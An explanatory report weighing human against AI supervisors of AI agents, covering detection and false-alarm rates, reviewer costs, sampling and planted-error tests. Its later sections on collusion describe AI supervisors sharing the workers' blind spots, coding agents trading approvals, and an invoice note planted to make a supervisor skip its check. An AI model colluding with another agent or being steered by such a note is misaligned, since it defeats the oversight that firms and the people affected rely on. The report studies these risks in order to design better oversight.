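# AI supervisors or human supervisors for AI workers: which can be made safe?

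## Supervising AI workers: the two options and what would count as safe

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as editing files, sending messages, calling other software and spending money. Someone has to act on a chatbot's bad answer before it does harm, whereas an agent takes the action itself. Organisations that use agents therefore need a way to check the agents' work and to correct or halt it. The supervisors can be people or other AI systems.

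A hypothetical company of sixty people sells booking software to hotels. Some of its AI agents write code, some answer hotels' questions at all hours and can grant refunds, and others match suppliers' invoices to orders and send the payments. One night an invoice arrives from a familiar supplier with new bank details. The change may be genuine or fraudulent, and if the agent pays a fraudster, the money may be gone by morning. The company could hire people to check payments, refunds and code changes around the clock. Or it could use another AI system to compare the new details with the old ones, hold suspicious payments, and wake the finance manager for the few cases that need her. Human reviewers would have to be paid, and work would have to wait for their review. The AI system is quick and works through the night, but the company has to find out how well it catches problems, and who would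 notice if it missed them.

The example goes a little beyond current practice. Perhaps the closest real firm is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which has studied its own workforce. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives some of the results: code commits (recorded changes to software) per engineer rose about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026, AI assistants increasingly review purchase requests, and each accounts-payable employee processed 1.4 times as many invoices. But Anthropic still has accounts-payable employees, and these figures do not show agents releasing money on their own.

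### Terms and scale

An *AI-run organisation* is an organisation, or a unit of one, in which AI agents do most of the work, including some of the management. Its *worker agents* carry out the tasks. A *supervisor* is a person or system that approves, watches or reviews a worker agent's actions and can correct or stop them. An *AI supervisor* is an AI system in that role, whether its owners call it a manager, reviewer, monitor or auditor. *Escalation* is when an AI supervisor passes a case to a person to decide.

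In management, *span of control* is the number of workers one supervisor can effectively oversee. There is no settled figure for AI agents. At Daytona, a 30-person AI startup, each of the 16 engineers oversees about five agents, according to Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots*. Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive, says he has learnt to run no more than two or three at once (Clark, 2026, *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*). Both figures describe what people do, which is weaker evidence than measuring how many agents they can oversee well.

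In 2026 some firms were running far more agents than such spans cover. By its own count, Anthropic's main internal platform was running about 30,000 research and engineering agents at any given moment in August (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters). *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the company's headcount above 3,500, so the platform alone had roughly eight agents running for each employee.

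Hours show a similar pattern. By August, agents directed by employees ran for about six hours for every hour those employees worked, and for 19 in the research organisations. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that Anthropic assumed a 40-hour week for each person, added up the running time of agents and their subagents, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. The agents' hours represent a great deal of activity that somebody may have to check, though six times the hours does not mean six times the work or the value.

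The use of AI agents has spread beyond Anthropic, which is an unusual employer because it builds the agents it uses. Clark cites McKinsey's finding that 40 per cent of companies with revenue of $1 billion or more use agents widely, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, while the share among smaller firms has stayed at 22 per cent. *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Bill McDermott, who runs the business-software company ServiceNow, predicts 2.5 agents for every human in the near future.

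### Before, during and after an action

A supervisor can approve an action before it happens, monitor work in progress, or audit it afterwards. In the hotel-software company, a supervisor who approves payments must release each one before it goes out. A supervisor who monitors them follows the night's payments as they go out and can halt the rest. A supervisor who audits them reads the payment records the next day.

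Approval can prevent a harm altogether, but it also delays every harmless action. Monitoring can stop only what the agent has not yet done. An audit happens too late to stop a payment, but it can uncover problems that are not visible in any single payment, such as one large purchase that an agent has split into ten small ones, each below the limit that would have triggered a check.

Three arrangements differ in how much of this falls to people:

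- With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve an action before it takes effect.
- With a *human on the loop*, a person watches and can step in, but actions do not wait for approval.
- Under *delegated supervision*, AI supervisors do the routine checking and people see only part of it.

Anthropic's internal platform is a working example of delegated supervision. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor screens every agent action before execution, usually within seconds. A separate system then reviews the records and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person each week, or one for every 2,000 flagged transcripts.

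One firm can use all three arrangements at once. The hotel-software company might require a person's approval for any change of bank details, have someone watch refunds as they go out, and leave routine code checks to an AI supervisor. *How to run a company* (Oreskovic, 2026) covers a conference where Diya Jolly, product and technology chief at the accounting-software firm Xero, distinguished between types of task. She said an agent can go "pretty far" when the outcome is deterministic and a firm can test it against the desired result, but taking the human out becomes hard when the decision involves judgement.

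The loop vocabulary fits agents imperfectly. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out that it developed around systems with identifiable points at which a person could intervene. Their running example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves each reply, there is no point in having the agent. If she only looks at aggregate patterns, she may learn of a breach of confidence after the damage has built up. They propose that she do much of her work before the agent starts, by setting out the rules, constraints and values it must work under and the conditions for escalation. Afterwards, she would inspect the records and revise those rules.

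This differs from approving an action, because she sets the terms for a whole stretch of work at once. Delegated supervision needs the same preparation, since somebody has to decide what the AI supervisor should stop and what it should escalate. A manager can leave much of this unsaid with a new employee and count on training, colleagues and conversation to fill it in. Baum and colleagues argue that none of those channels works reliably for an agent, so the purposes behind the rules have to be explicit as well.

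### Misses and false alarms

Any supervisor can make two kinds of error. Its *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions it flags.

Suppose the company's agents prepare 1,000 payments in a month, of which 10 are harmful (duplicates, wrong amounts or fraud). The AI supervisor holds 8 of the 10 and lets 2 through, so its miss rate is 20 per cent. It also holds 99 of the 990 good payments, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The finance manager therefore receives 107 held payments, of which only about one in thirteen is harmful. If only one payment in 1,000 were harmful, the same supervisor would send her about 100 false alarms a month and, on average, less than one harmful payment.

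Judging a supervisor takes both rates, because one that flags everything misses nothing, and one that flags nothing never raises a false alarm. Neither rate can be worked out from the number of actions a supervisor stops. In August, Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or upwards of 20,000. The low share might mean that the agents seldom misbehave. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that this is Anthropic's own view of individual agents. But a monitor that missed most misbehaviour could produce the same number. Telling which explanation is right requires knowing how many harmful actions there were, including those that nobody caught.

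### Four tests of safe supervision

No supervisor catches every problem, so supervision counts as safe here if it meets four conditions: the organisation knows how often the supervisor catches problems, the supervisor's errors are independent of the worker's, a person can stop the work in time, and someone is accountable for the outcome. These conditions apply equally to human and AI supervisors, and putting a person in charge does not by itself meet any of them.

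The *detection rate* is the share of harmful actions that the supervisor catches. A firm needs it to decide how much to delegate and where to add a second check. It is hard to measure for agents because they tend to fail without any error message, or, as Clark puts it, "muck up silently". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an analysis of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which found that a code-review tool would have caught roughly a third of them before release. The tool would therefore have missed about two thirds, but these bugs may well be harder to catch than most, since they had all got past whatever checks were in place at the time. The figure also leaves out false alarms.

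The same requirement applies to human supervisors. If a finance manager approves 300 payments in an afternoon, her company doesn't know how often she misses a bad invoice unless it has tested her by planting some. For some work, even this test would fail because nobody can say with confidence which outputs are bad. *Scalable oversight* is research on methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves.

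*Independence* matters because a second check adds safety only when it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose a payment agent and its supervisor each miss one forged invoice in ten. If their failures are independent, one forgery in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same forgeries, one in ten still does. The main worry about the independence of AI supervisors is the *shared blind spot*, a kind of error that worker and supervisor both fail to detect, often because they are the same or similar models.

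Giving the supervisor different information from the worker may help. Clement Pang, who builds software for coordinating large numbers of agents, told an audience that AI code reviewers without access to the original discussion regularly find an option the first agent missed (recorded in Wroblewski 2026, *Crazy Agent Scale*). This is a practitioner's impression with no count to support it, and the reviewer may still run on the same model as the first agent.

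Human supervisors can also lose their independence through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. According to The Sociable's *Onboarding AI agents Can Be Like Onboarding New Employees*, the World Economic Forum's playbook on agents warns that overwhelmed supervisors may defer to the agents' recommendations. For example, a manager who reads only the payment agent's summary of an invoice has no independent information to check the agent's work against.

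*Stopping the work in time* requires someone to learn of the trouble, understand it and decide what to do before the harm becomes irreversible. ServiceNow's McDermott wants a kill switch for agents, Kobie reports, but a person must take all these steps before using one. There may be only minutes to stop a bank transfer, and perhaps days to catch a flaw in code that has not yet gone live. Anthropic found that in the longest sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, working time before a stop rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. A person who checks only when the agent stops would therefore learn of trouble later.

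An AI supervisor has the advantage of being able to block an action in seconds. The test still requires a person who can stop the work, because otherwise nothing could stop it if the AI supervisor went wrong. A human supervisor also fails the test if they are asleep or have no access to the controls.

*Answering for the outcome* means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain what happened, put it right and bear the consequences. An agent cannot do this because, according to the World Economic Forum, it has no clear legal status, moral responsibility or reputation to protect. Without an answerable party, people harmed by the agent cannot seek redress from anyone, and the firm's staff have little reason to fix a weak check.

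However, naming someone on an organisation chart is not enough. That person must also have had some means of preventing the harm, or they are only someone to blame. Baum and colleagues argue that being answerable depends on having had an earlier chance to take precautions, whether or not the person was at fault. On their account, if the finance manager decided that small payments to new bank details could go out unchecked, she owes an explanation when one of them reaches a fraudster, even if the rule looked sensible when she made it.

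An arrangement may do well on one test and badly on another. A manager who signs off every payment can stop any of them and answers for the result, but her detection rate may be unknown and her judgement may depend on the agent's. An AI supervisor could have a carefully measured detection rate but no one available to act on its alarms.

### The two positions

One side argues that human supervisors cancel most of the gain from AI workers, because there are too many agents, acting too quickly, for people to check. It concludes that AI should do most of the supervising, while people set the rules, decide the hard cases and keep the power to stop the work.

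The other side holds that AI supervisors may undermine the oversight they are meant to extend, because they can fail in the same cases as the workers and they control what people see. It therefore wants people to keep directly supervising consequential work, even if that means using slower or fewer agents.

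## The argument that human supervisors cancel the gain from AI workers

The case against human supervisors is mainly economic. In its simplest form it runs:

1. AI workers are valuable because they are fast, cheap and numerous.
2. Human review is slow, costly and scarce.
3. People have to review everything the AI workers do.
4. So the reviewers set the organisation's pace and much of its cost, and most of the gain from AI workers disappears.
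5. So AI should do most of the supervising.

Ben Shiller, an economist at Brandeis University, says in Lichtenberg's *‘The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero’* (2026) that a firm can add AI workers almost instantly at any hour, and that they are so much cheaper than people that slightly worse work doesn't matter. In *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, an extract from his 2026 book, Cheek regards the time human reviewers take to meet and agree on pricing changes, supply routing and customer queries as a bottleneck with no safety value. He would still keep people for cases where delegating to AI could do real damage.

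Legal scholars have put the point more cautiously. Noam Kolt writes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that relying too heavily on human oversight is impractical and "undermines the very purpose of developing and using AI agents". Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt add in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that even effective oversight can be costly enough to undermine agents' "core value proposition, namely, the ability to operate autonomously". The latter claim is one sentence in a long article on European law, and its only support is a reference to Kolt's earlier piece. It gives no evidence of how large the costs are or how often they arise.

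Emre Kazim concludes from this argument, in *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), that AI systems should monitor other AI systems under rules that people set, with people accountable for the results. Kazim co-founded Holistic AI, an AI-governance company, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

None of these writers thinks people should review everything. They treat full review as the default their opponents defend, and much of the argument's force depends on whether that is fair.

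### How many reviewers a firm needs

A simple formula gives the number of people who must be at work at any one time:

reviewers needed = agents × outputs per hour × share reviewed × hours per review

Suppose the hotel-software company runs 100 agents, each producing 12 outputs an hour, and a review takes three minutes, or 0.05 hours. Reviewing every output takes 100 × 12 × 1 × 0.05 = 60 reviewers, and reviewing a 5 per cent sample takes 3. But the agents work all 168 hours of the week. If each person works 40 hours, keeping 60 reviewers on duty takes about 250 staff, more than four times the company's original 60.

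These figures are minimums, because the formula assumes that work arrives at even intervals. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, treats escalations as a queue in which cases arrive at random and take varying times to review. If the cases fill all of the reviewers' time, the expected wait grows without limit, as it would for three reviewers who receive 60 cases an hour averaging three minutes each. On the same assumptions, a fourth reviewer would cut the average wait to about a minute and a half.

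How long a firm can wait for a review depends on how long it has to undo the action before the cost of undoing it rises. *SARC* calls this period the reversibility window. If no reviewer can reach a case within the window, *SARC* requires the system to refuse the action. This prevents the harm, but the firm also loses any good work the system refuses.

Rework also takes up human time. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team with an AI system that drafts work using almost no human time. The team still has to review each draft and deal with anything that later comes back as a complaint or repair, all within the same working hours. If review and rework take more time than the drafts save, or make the time per case much less predictable, the whole queue can slow down, including the tasks that people still do by hand.

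A firm that hires too few reviewers may not notice anything wrong at first. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a general limit, which is that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each review needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Beyond that limit, reviews often become shallower. Patent offices offer some evidence of this. When a promotion cuts the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less often valid.

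### What a sample catches

Reviewing 5 per cent of outputs is affordable, but it misses any harmful acts in the other 95 per cent. If reviewers choose outputs at random and recognise every fault they see, they have a 5 per cent chance of seeing an agent's single harmful act. If the agent commits 20, the chance that they see at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. It takes 59 harmful acts for the chance to pass 95 per cent.

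Sampling therefore tends to catch mistakes an agent repeats but miss those it makes only once. If the refund agent keeps refunding guests twice, a reviewer will probably notice eventually, and the company can then search its records for the other cases. If the payment agent sends money to a fraudster once, probably nobody will notice, and even if someone does the next day, the company might not get the money back.

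Real reviewers do worse than this because they miss some of the faults they review. If they recognise only half of them, their chance of catching at least one of 20 harmful acts drops from 64 per cent to about 40 per cent.

A clean sample can also be misleading. In an eight-hour shift, the 100 agents produce 9,600 outputs and the reviewers read 480. If they find no harmful outputs, the company can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.6 per cent of all outputs are harmful, which could still mean up to about 60 harmful outputs per shift.

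### Why vigilance gets more expensive as AI improves

All of these calculations assume that reviewers check the AI's work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, argue that getting them to do so costs more as AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains the idea informally. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, and they say Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case of it.

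In this general model, an AI system makes an error with probability *p*, and a reviewer decides how carefully to check its output. More effort makes her more likely to catch an error, but effort is a burden to her. Her employer cannot see how hard she tries and can base her pay only on whether the final output is correct. Her pay cannot fall below zero, so the employer cannot fine her for missing an error. She chooses the level of effort that leaves her best off.

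Suppose that checking an invoice properly takes effort the reviewer values at $1 and catches every error, and that the company pays her a bonus for each invoice that turns out to be correct. If she approves an invoice without checking it, she saves $1 of effort and loses the bonus only if the AI was wrong. If the AI gets a fraction *p* of invoices wrong, the bonus must therefore be at least $1/*p* to make checking worthwhile. That is $20 if one invoice in 20 is wrong, and $1,000 if one in 1,000 is wrong. In the second case, the company would owe $1,000 on almost every invoice whether she checked or not, because the AI is nearly always right.

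Yin and colleagues show that when pay is a linear function of correctness and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, expected pay must rise at least in proportion to 1/*p*. For more complex rules, such as a large prize for a month without errors, the minimum they prove grows more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p* if the reviewer is indifferent to risk, but it still has no upper limit as the AI approaches perfection.

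Wharton lists three ways a firm might rationally respond: it could hold back from advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua modeled a similar tension between AI quality and human effort and tested it on 181 recruiters.

The paradox is a serious problem for a firm that pays reviewers by results, but it arises only if the employer has nothing better to reward than correct outputs. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. Suppose the company secretly makes one invoice in 20 a forgery and pays the reviewer $20 for each one she catches. Skipping a check now costs her $1 on average, however reliable the AI is. The company pays about $1 per invoice, just enough to compensate her for the effort of checking. It also learns how often she catches the forgeries, though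 it must make sure that none of them is ever paid. The method works only if she can't tell planted errors from real ones, which the researchers acknowledge is an important practical question. They suggest reusing real mistakes the AI has made in the past.

Sending reviewers a more suspicious set of cases also helps, because it lowers the bonus they need. Ten of the 1,000 payments in the earlier example were harmful, so a reviewer who saw them all would need a bonus of about $100 for each harmful payment caught. The AI supervisor held 107 payments, 8 of them harmful, so a reviewer who saw only those would need about $13. But nobody would check the two harmful payments the AI supervisor let through.

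### How much of the gain survives full review

The simplest reply to the cost argument is that checking work is often quicker than doing it. If a person would need five minutes to produce each of the hotel company's outputs, its 100 agents do the work of 100 people, and 60 reviewers cancel much of the saving. If a person would need half an hour, the same agents do the work of 600 people, and 60 reviewers cancel little of it. The comparison depends on how long a review takes relative to doing the work, not on the number of agents.

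*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, includes some measurements of that ratio. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses them to calculate the effect of having an expert review every draft. On average, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a result, or 27 per cent as long. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, so it was roughly 90 times faster than the expert, not counting review time.

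Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39 per cent of the time. If the expert reviews one draft and redoes the task from scratch whenever it falls short, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times faster than working unaided. *Counting the Bandages* points out that this figure depends heavily on assuming that a failed draft is worthless. If every fault were trivial to fix, the process would be 3.56 times faster, and the true figure lies between the two.

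A better model can move a firm up this range, but not much beyond it. Even if drafts were perfect and appeared instantly, review would still take 109 minutes, so the speed-up could not exceed about 3.7 times unless review became faster. The calculation also assumes that human supervisors never make a mistake, which favours them.

Whether full human review cancels the gain from AI workers depends on the comparison. Review cuts the speedup from 90 times to less than four, which loses most of what unsupervised agents seem to offer, but a firm that reviews all its agents' work could still be much faster than a firm without agents. People who say that oversight defeats the purpose of agents usually have the 90-fold speedup in mind, but that figure includes unchecked work that may be wrong.

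*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives a more general form of the same limit, using Amdahl's law from computing. If people must still do a fixed share of a job, the speed-up can never exceed one divided by that share, however many agents the firm adds. The limit is fivefold if people do 20 per cent of the job and twentyfold if they do 5 per cent. A firm can also use its agents to do more routine work in the same time instead of finishing a fixed job sooner. The paper's simulations illustrate these results, which follow from the model's assumptions, but do not test them against real firms.

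AI workers may bring no gain at first. Cheek warns of a "reliability tax" when a firm first deploys an agent and people spend longer auditing its work than they would have spent doing it. He thinks the firms that succeed will be those that persist through this period and come to trust their agents. However, a few months of good results, like a sample, are better evidence about common errors than about rare ones, which may not appear in them.

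### Keeping human review for the actions that need it

The argument's weakest assumption is that people must review everything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would have automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and refer actions to people if they are irreversible, high-impact, novel, uncertain or directed outside the organisation. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes a similar proposal for lessons that software agents draw from evidence such as machine logs and pass on to later agents. People would review only proposed lessons that are contested, cross a boundary of authority or carry serious risk.

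This greatly changes the staffing calculation. If 2 per cent of the hotel company's 1,200 outputs an hour involve something like new bank details, people have 24 to review each hour. Four reviewers could give each one ten minutes, more than three times as long as before. A bank transfer can usually wait ten minutes, and the agents can carry on with other work in the meantime.

Selective review might be safer than full review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention runs down with every case. In the model, safety peaks when the system escalates only some actions, because routine cases use up attention that the dangerous ones need. Since the result doesn't come from observing people, it shows that full review could backfire but not how often it does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which targeted escalation improved the detection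 of harmful actions by about 15 per cent over blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones. Also showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing. But fact-checking has known answers and no opponent, whereas a fraudster would try to produce invoices that the AI confidently accepts.

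The difficulty with selective review is deciding what people see. A fixed rule, such as "hold every change of bank details", needs no AI judgement and leaves little room for error in the cases it covers, but it misses harmful actions that nobody thought to list. If an AI system decides which actions look risky, it is an AI supervisor, and everything it doesn't flag goes through without human review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already work this way.

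The right share to review is also hard to guess from a system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. The hotel company would need about 24 reviewers for the first system and 18 for the second. A firm probably needs to know both how many mistakes a system makes and how well they stand out from its good work.

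Over time, selective review could also make good reviewers harder to find. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* warns that people who see only rare, difficult cases lose the routine practice that prepares them for those cases. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) adds that people become experts by doing ordinary work, so a firm that automates its junior jobs may later have nobody able to check its agents. Critics of human supervision are right that reviewers are scarce, but replacing more of them with AI would make the scarcity worse.

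### Where the cost argument holds

Catalini and colleagues sort work by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification depends on the expert's wage and experience, and on how long a mistake takes to show, which can be milliseconds for an error caught by a compiler or years for a bad investment.

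If a task is cheap both to automate and to verify, a firm can automate it and afford to check the work. If it is cheap to automate but expensive to verify, it falls into what Catalini and colleagues call a "runaway risk zone", where each firm has a financial reason to use agents without checking them, and others bear part of the harm. Their model is theoretical and does not measure how much work falls into each group, but it suggests that the cost argument should be judged task by task.

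| Kind of work | Example | Does human supervision cancel the gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Quick, objective check | Code with good tests | No, because checking is cheap and software can do much of it |
| Long work that an expert can judge | A report or legal draft | Partly, because review limits the speed-up but usually takes less time than the work |
| Many small, reversible actions | Routine refunds | No, because people can review a sample and correct habits |
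| A few irreversible actions | Changes of bank details | No, because people can review every one |
| Many irreversible actions at high speed | Automated trading | Yes, because people can neither keep up nor safely rely on a sample |
| Judgements that take years to prove right or wrong | Investment strategy | Often, because even an expert cannot check the result cheaply |

Kazim's strongest examples come from high-speed work. He notes that a single fraud-detection model may evaluate millions of transactions an hour. Even at three seconds each, reviewing one million an hour would take more than 800 people working at once. No plausible improvement in human review would let people keep up, although they can still review the few transactions that such a system blocks or that involve very large sums.

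But the high cost of human supervisors does not show that an AI supervisor would be safe. An AI supervisor is safe only if it catches enough of the harmful actions, and the cost of human reviewers is no evidence that it will. For slow judgements such as investment strategy, the lack of feedback that makes human review expensive also makes it hard to find out how well an AI supervisor is doing. Kolt calls heavy human oversight impractical, then immediately describes AI monitoring as promising but "potentially perilous", since the monitors are open to the same risks as the agents. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots.

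A firm that cannot afford to check its agents has other choices. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, and slowing the system or pausing low-priority agents when the work exceeds it. The firm could also keep some work with people. Each option gives up part of the gain, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an AI supervisor would let through.

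## The argument that AI supervisors dissolve the oversight they extend

Critics of AI supervision argue that oversight consists of people knowing what the workers are doing and being able to change it, and that a firm loses some of that knowledge with every check it hands to an AI supervisor. They can make this argument even if supporters are right about speed and price. The hotel-software company could have an AI supervisor for every agent and a clean report every morning while its finance manager has no idea whether the payments are sound.

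AI supervisors could undermine the oversight they extend in four ways. Nobody may be checking the supervisor, or the supervisor may side with the workers. Instructions and reports may lose their meaning as they pass through layers of management. The supervisor may also miss the same errors as the workers. Economists studied most of these problems in human organisations decades before AI agents existed, so the argument depends largely on what changes when the supervisor is software.

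### Who monitors the monitor?

The payment agent needs a supervisor because it might make mistakes or misbehave. If the supervisor is another AI system, then by the same reasoning it needs a supervisor too, and so on without end. The Roman satirist Juvenal raised this problem about the men who guarded other men's wives. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) points out that needing an infinite chain of guardians would seem to make enforcement impossible, because the supply of guardians is finite.

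If every supervisor covers ten others, 1,000 worker agents need 100 supervisors, those need 10, and those need one. A firm might well be able to afford these 111 supervisors, about one for every nine workers. The real difficulty is that nobody checks the supervisor at the top, and everything below depends on it.

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed a way to end the regress of supervisors in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), an article about why firms have bosses. When two men lift cargo into a truck together, nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each of them worked, so both have a reason to slack. A monitor would help, but he might slack too. Alchian and Demsetz's solution is to let the monitor keep whatever the team earns after paying everyone else, which makes him what economists call the residual claimant. He loses money if he watches carelessly,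 so nobody has to watch him.

An AI system can't hold that position in any ordinary sense, because it has no money of its own to lose. The company's owners do, so on this account the chain of AI supervisors ends with them. That gives the owners a reason to care about missed forgeries but not necessarily a way to find out about them. The monitor in the 1972 article watches the cargo handlers himself, whereas an owner who relies on AI supervisors learns of a forgery only if one of them reports it or the owner finds money missing. The owners also have less reason to care when the harm falls on someone else, such as a hotel guest whose details an agent leaks.

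*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) presents an economic model in which a system designer can't observe what each worker agent does, so she employs an AI supervisor. The more the supervisor spends on monitoring, the more accurately it can measure the team's performance. But the supervisor is also self-interested and needs its own reward for monitoring. Ray finds that it can strengthen the workers' incentives but also brings "a second layer of incentive frictions". The model is purely theoretical and applies only as far as real AI agents weigh rewards against costs as it assumes.

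Hurwicz thinks the regress often stops early, and he gives several ways this can happen. Some enforcement needs no guardian, such as a car park device that slashes the tyres of any car leaving by the wrong exit. The hotel company's equivalent would be a bank account that blocks transfers to new details for 24 hours, whatever the agent and its supervisor have concluded. The block would delay genuine changes as well as forged ones, but it wouldn't rely on anyone's judgement.

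Other guardians behave well because their own ethics rule out corruption. Hurwicz calls them *intervenors* if they also have the power to discipline the guardians below them, and he thinks they exist but are perhaps rare. A developer who trains an AI supervisor to be honest is trying to produce one. However, the regress began with doubt about whether the supervisor is trustworthy, and the developer's intention can't remove that doubt.

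Voters can also end the chain. The citizens whom the police are supposed to protect can vote out elected superiors who tolerate police corruption. The hotel company's suppliers might provide a similar check, since a supplier whose money went to a fraudster will complain even if the supervisor reported no problem. These checks work only for harms that an outsider notices, and usually after they have happened.

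Hurwicz allows for a circle in which guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. The circle works if being watched is enough to make a guard truthful. A firm could easily arrange three AI agents this way, but if all three overlook the same forgery, the circle won't catch it.

His last example is an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Senior judicial officials broke up the scheme with a sting operation, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame. The example complicates a common argument for AI supervisors, that they need not have a career or salary to protect. Such a supervisor has no job to save by hiding a failure, but it also has nothing to gain by exposing one.

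The firm can still run the sting itself, and it can learn much more from a sting on software than from one on a person. The hotel company could give a fixed version of its AI supervisor 10,000 invoices, including some forgeries, and see which forgeries it misses. It could then change one detail and run the same set again, whereas a person would remember the forgeries and get tired. The result applies to every copy of the supervisor, provided the company runs the same version with the same instructions on similar invoices. Testing can therefore replace much of the guarding, but somebody has to know which invoices are forged, and the supervisor has to behave in the test as it does at work.

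The regress argument doesn't show that delegation must fail, any more than it shows that courts or police forces must fail. But it does show that a firm can't settle who checks an AI supervisor just by naming a second one, unless the chain of checks eventually reaches a fixed limit, a test with known answers, or a person who can find out what happened.

### Collusion between supervisor and worker

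A capable supervisor is of little use if it reports whatever suits the worker. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the working paper behind an influential article of 1986, shows how this can happen even when the person at the top has designed everyone's pay sensibly. The model has three parties: a principal who wants the work done, a supervisor, and a worker, whom economists call the agent whether or not it is a machine. Tirole's factory example runs as follows:

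1. The worker makes pieces, some of which are faulty. Working harder reduces the faults, but he dislikes the effort.
2. The principal sees only that the pieces have arrived, so he can't base the worker's pay on their quality.
3. The supervisor inspects a sample and counts the faulty pieces. This is private information, because the principal doesn't see the sample.
4. The supervisor reports a number to the principal, and he can understate it.
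5. If the principal can see every payment that anyone makes, he has an easy solution. He pays the supervisor a fixed wage, which removes any reason to lie, and cuts the worker's pay when the report is bad.
6. If the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, this solution collapses. Suppose a bad report would cost the worker $100. He can offer $50 for a good one, and both of them come out $50 ahead.

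In this example, the supervisor always reports good work, so the principal might as well not employ him. Tirole says this complete failure is special to the example. If the principal can later observe something related to quality, such as customers' complaints, he can tie the supervisor's pay to it. Secret deals also do no harm in one case, when the supervisor doesn't mind risk and keeps the profits himself, as in Alchian and Demsetz, because he then has no principal to deceive.

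A principal might also outbid the worker by paying the supervisor, say, $120 for every fault reported. The principal then pays more for honest reports, and also rewards false alarms if the supervisor can invent faults as well as hide them.

Human organisations offer some evidence that such coalitions form. Tirole cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found it very hard to get information from foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly about their own workshops, because they mostly sided with the employees, without needing to be bribed. Tirole expects most hidden transfers to take a form other than money, and what matters is that the principal can't observe them or use them as evidence.

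The private information carries over to AI systems almost unchanged. A firm uses AI supervisors because people can't read everything its agents do, so the supervisors have information that the managers lack. But software can keep a complete record, so the hotel company could give the same log to a different auditor six months later, whereas Tirole's principal never gets to see the sample.

Side payments carry over less well to AI. AI agents don't need wages, but two coding agents that review each other's changes could trade approvals if training had left each inclined to get its own work accepted. Such a trade depends on each agent returning the favour. Tirole argues that long relationships help people keep these bargains, and that this is why organisations bring in consultants and move civil servants between posts. A firm can go much further with software by starting a new supervisor for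 every task, with no memory of earlier tasks and no channel to the worker except the work under review.

The work itself can still influence the supervisor. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to a worker who pays the supervisor not to monitor, before the supervisor has found anything to misreport. They find that the principal can ignore this danger if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply, which counts in favour of AI supervisors. The nearest AI equivalent involves no bribe. A fraudster, or the payment agent itself, might add a note to the invoice claiming that the finance manager has already approved it, and the supervisor might then skip the check.

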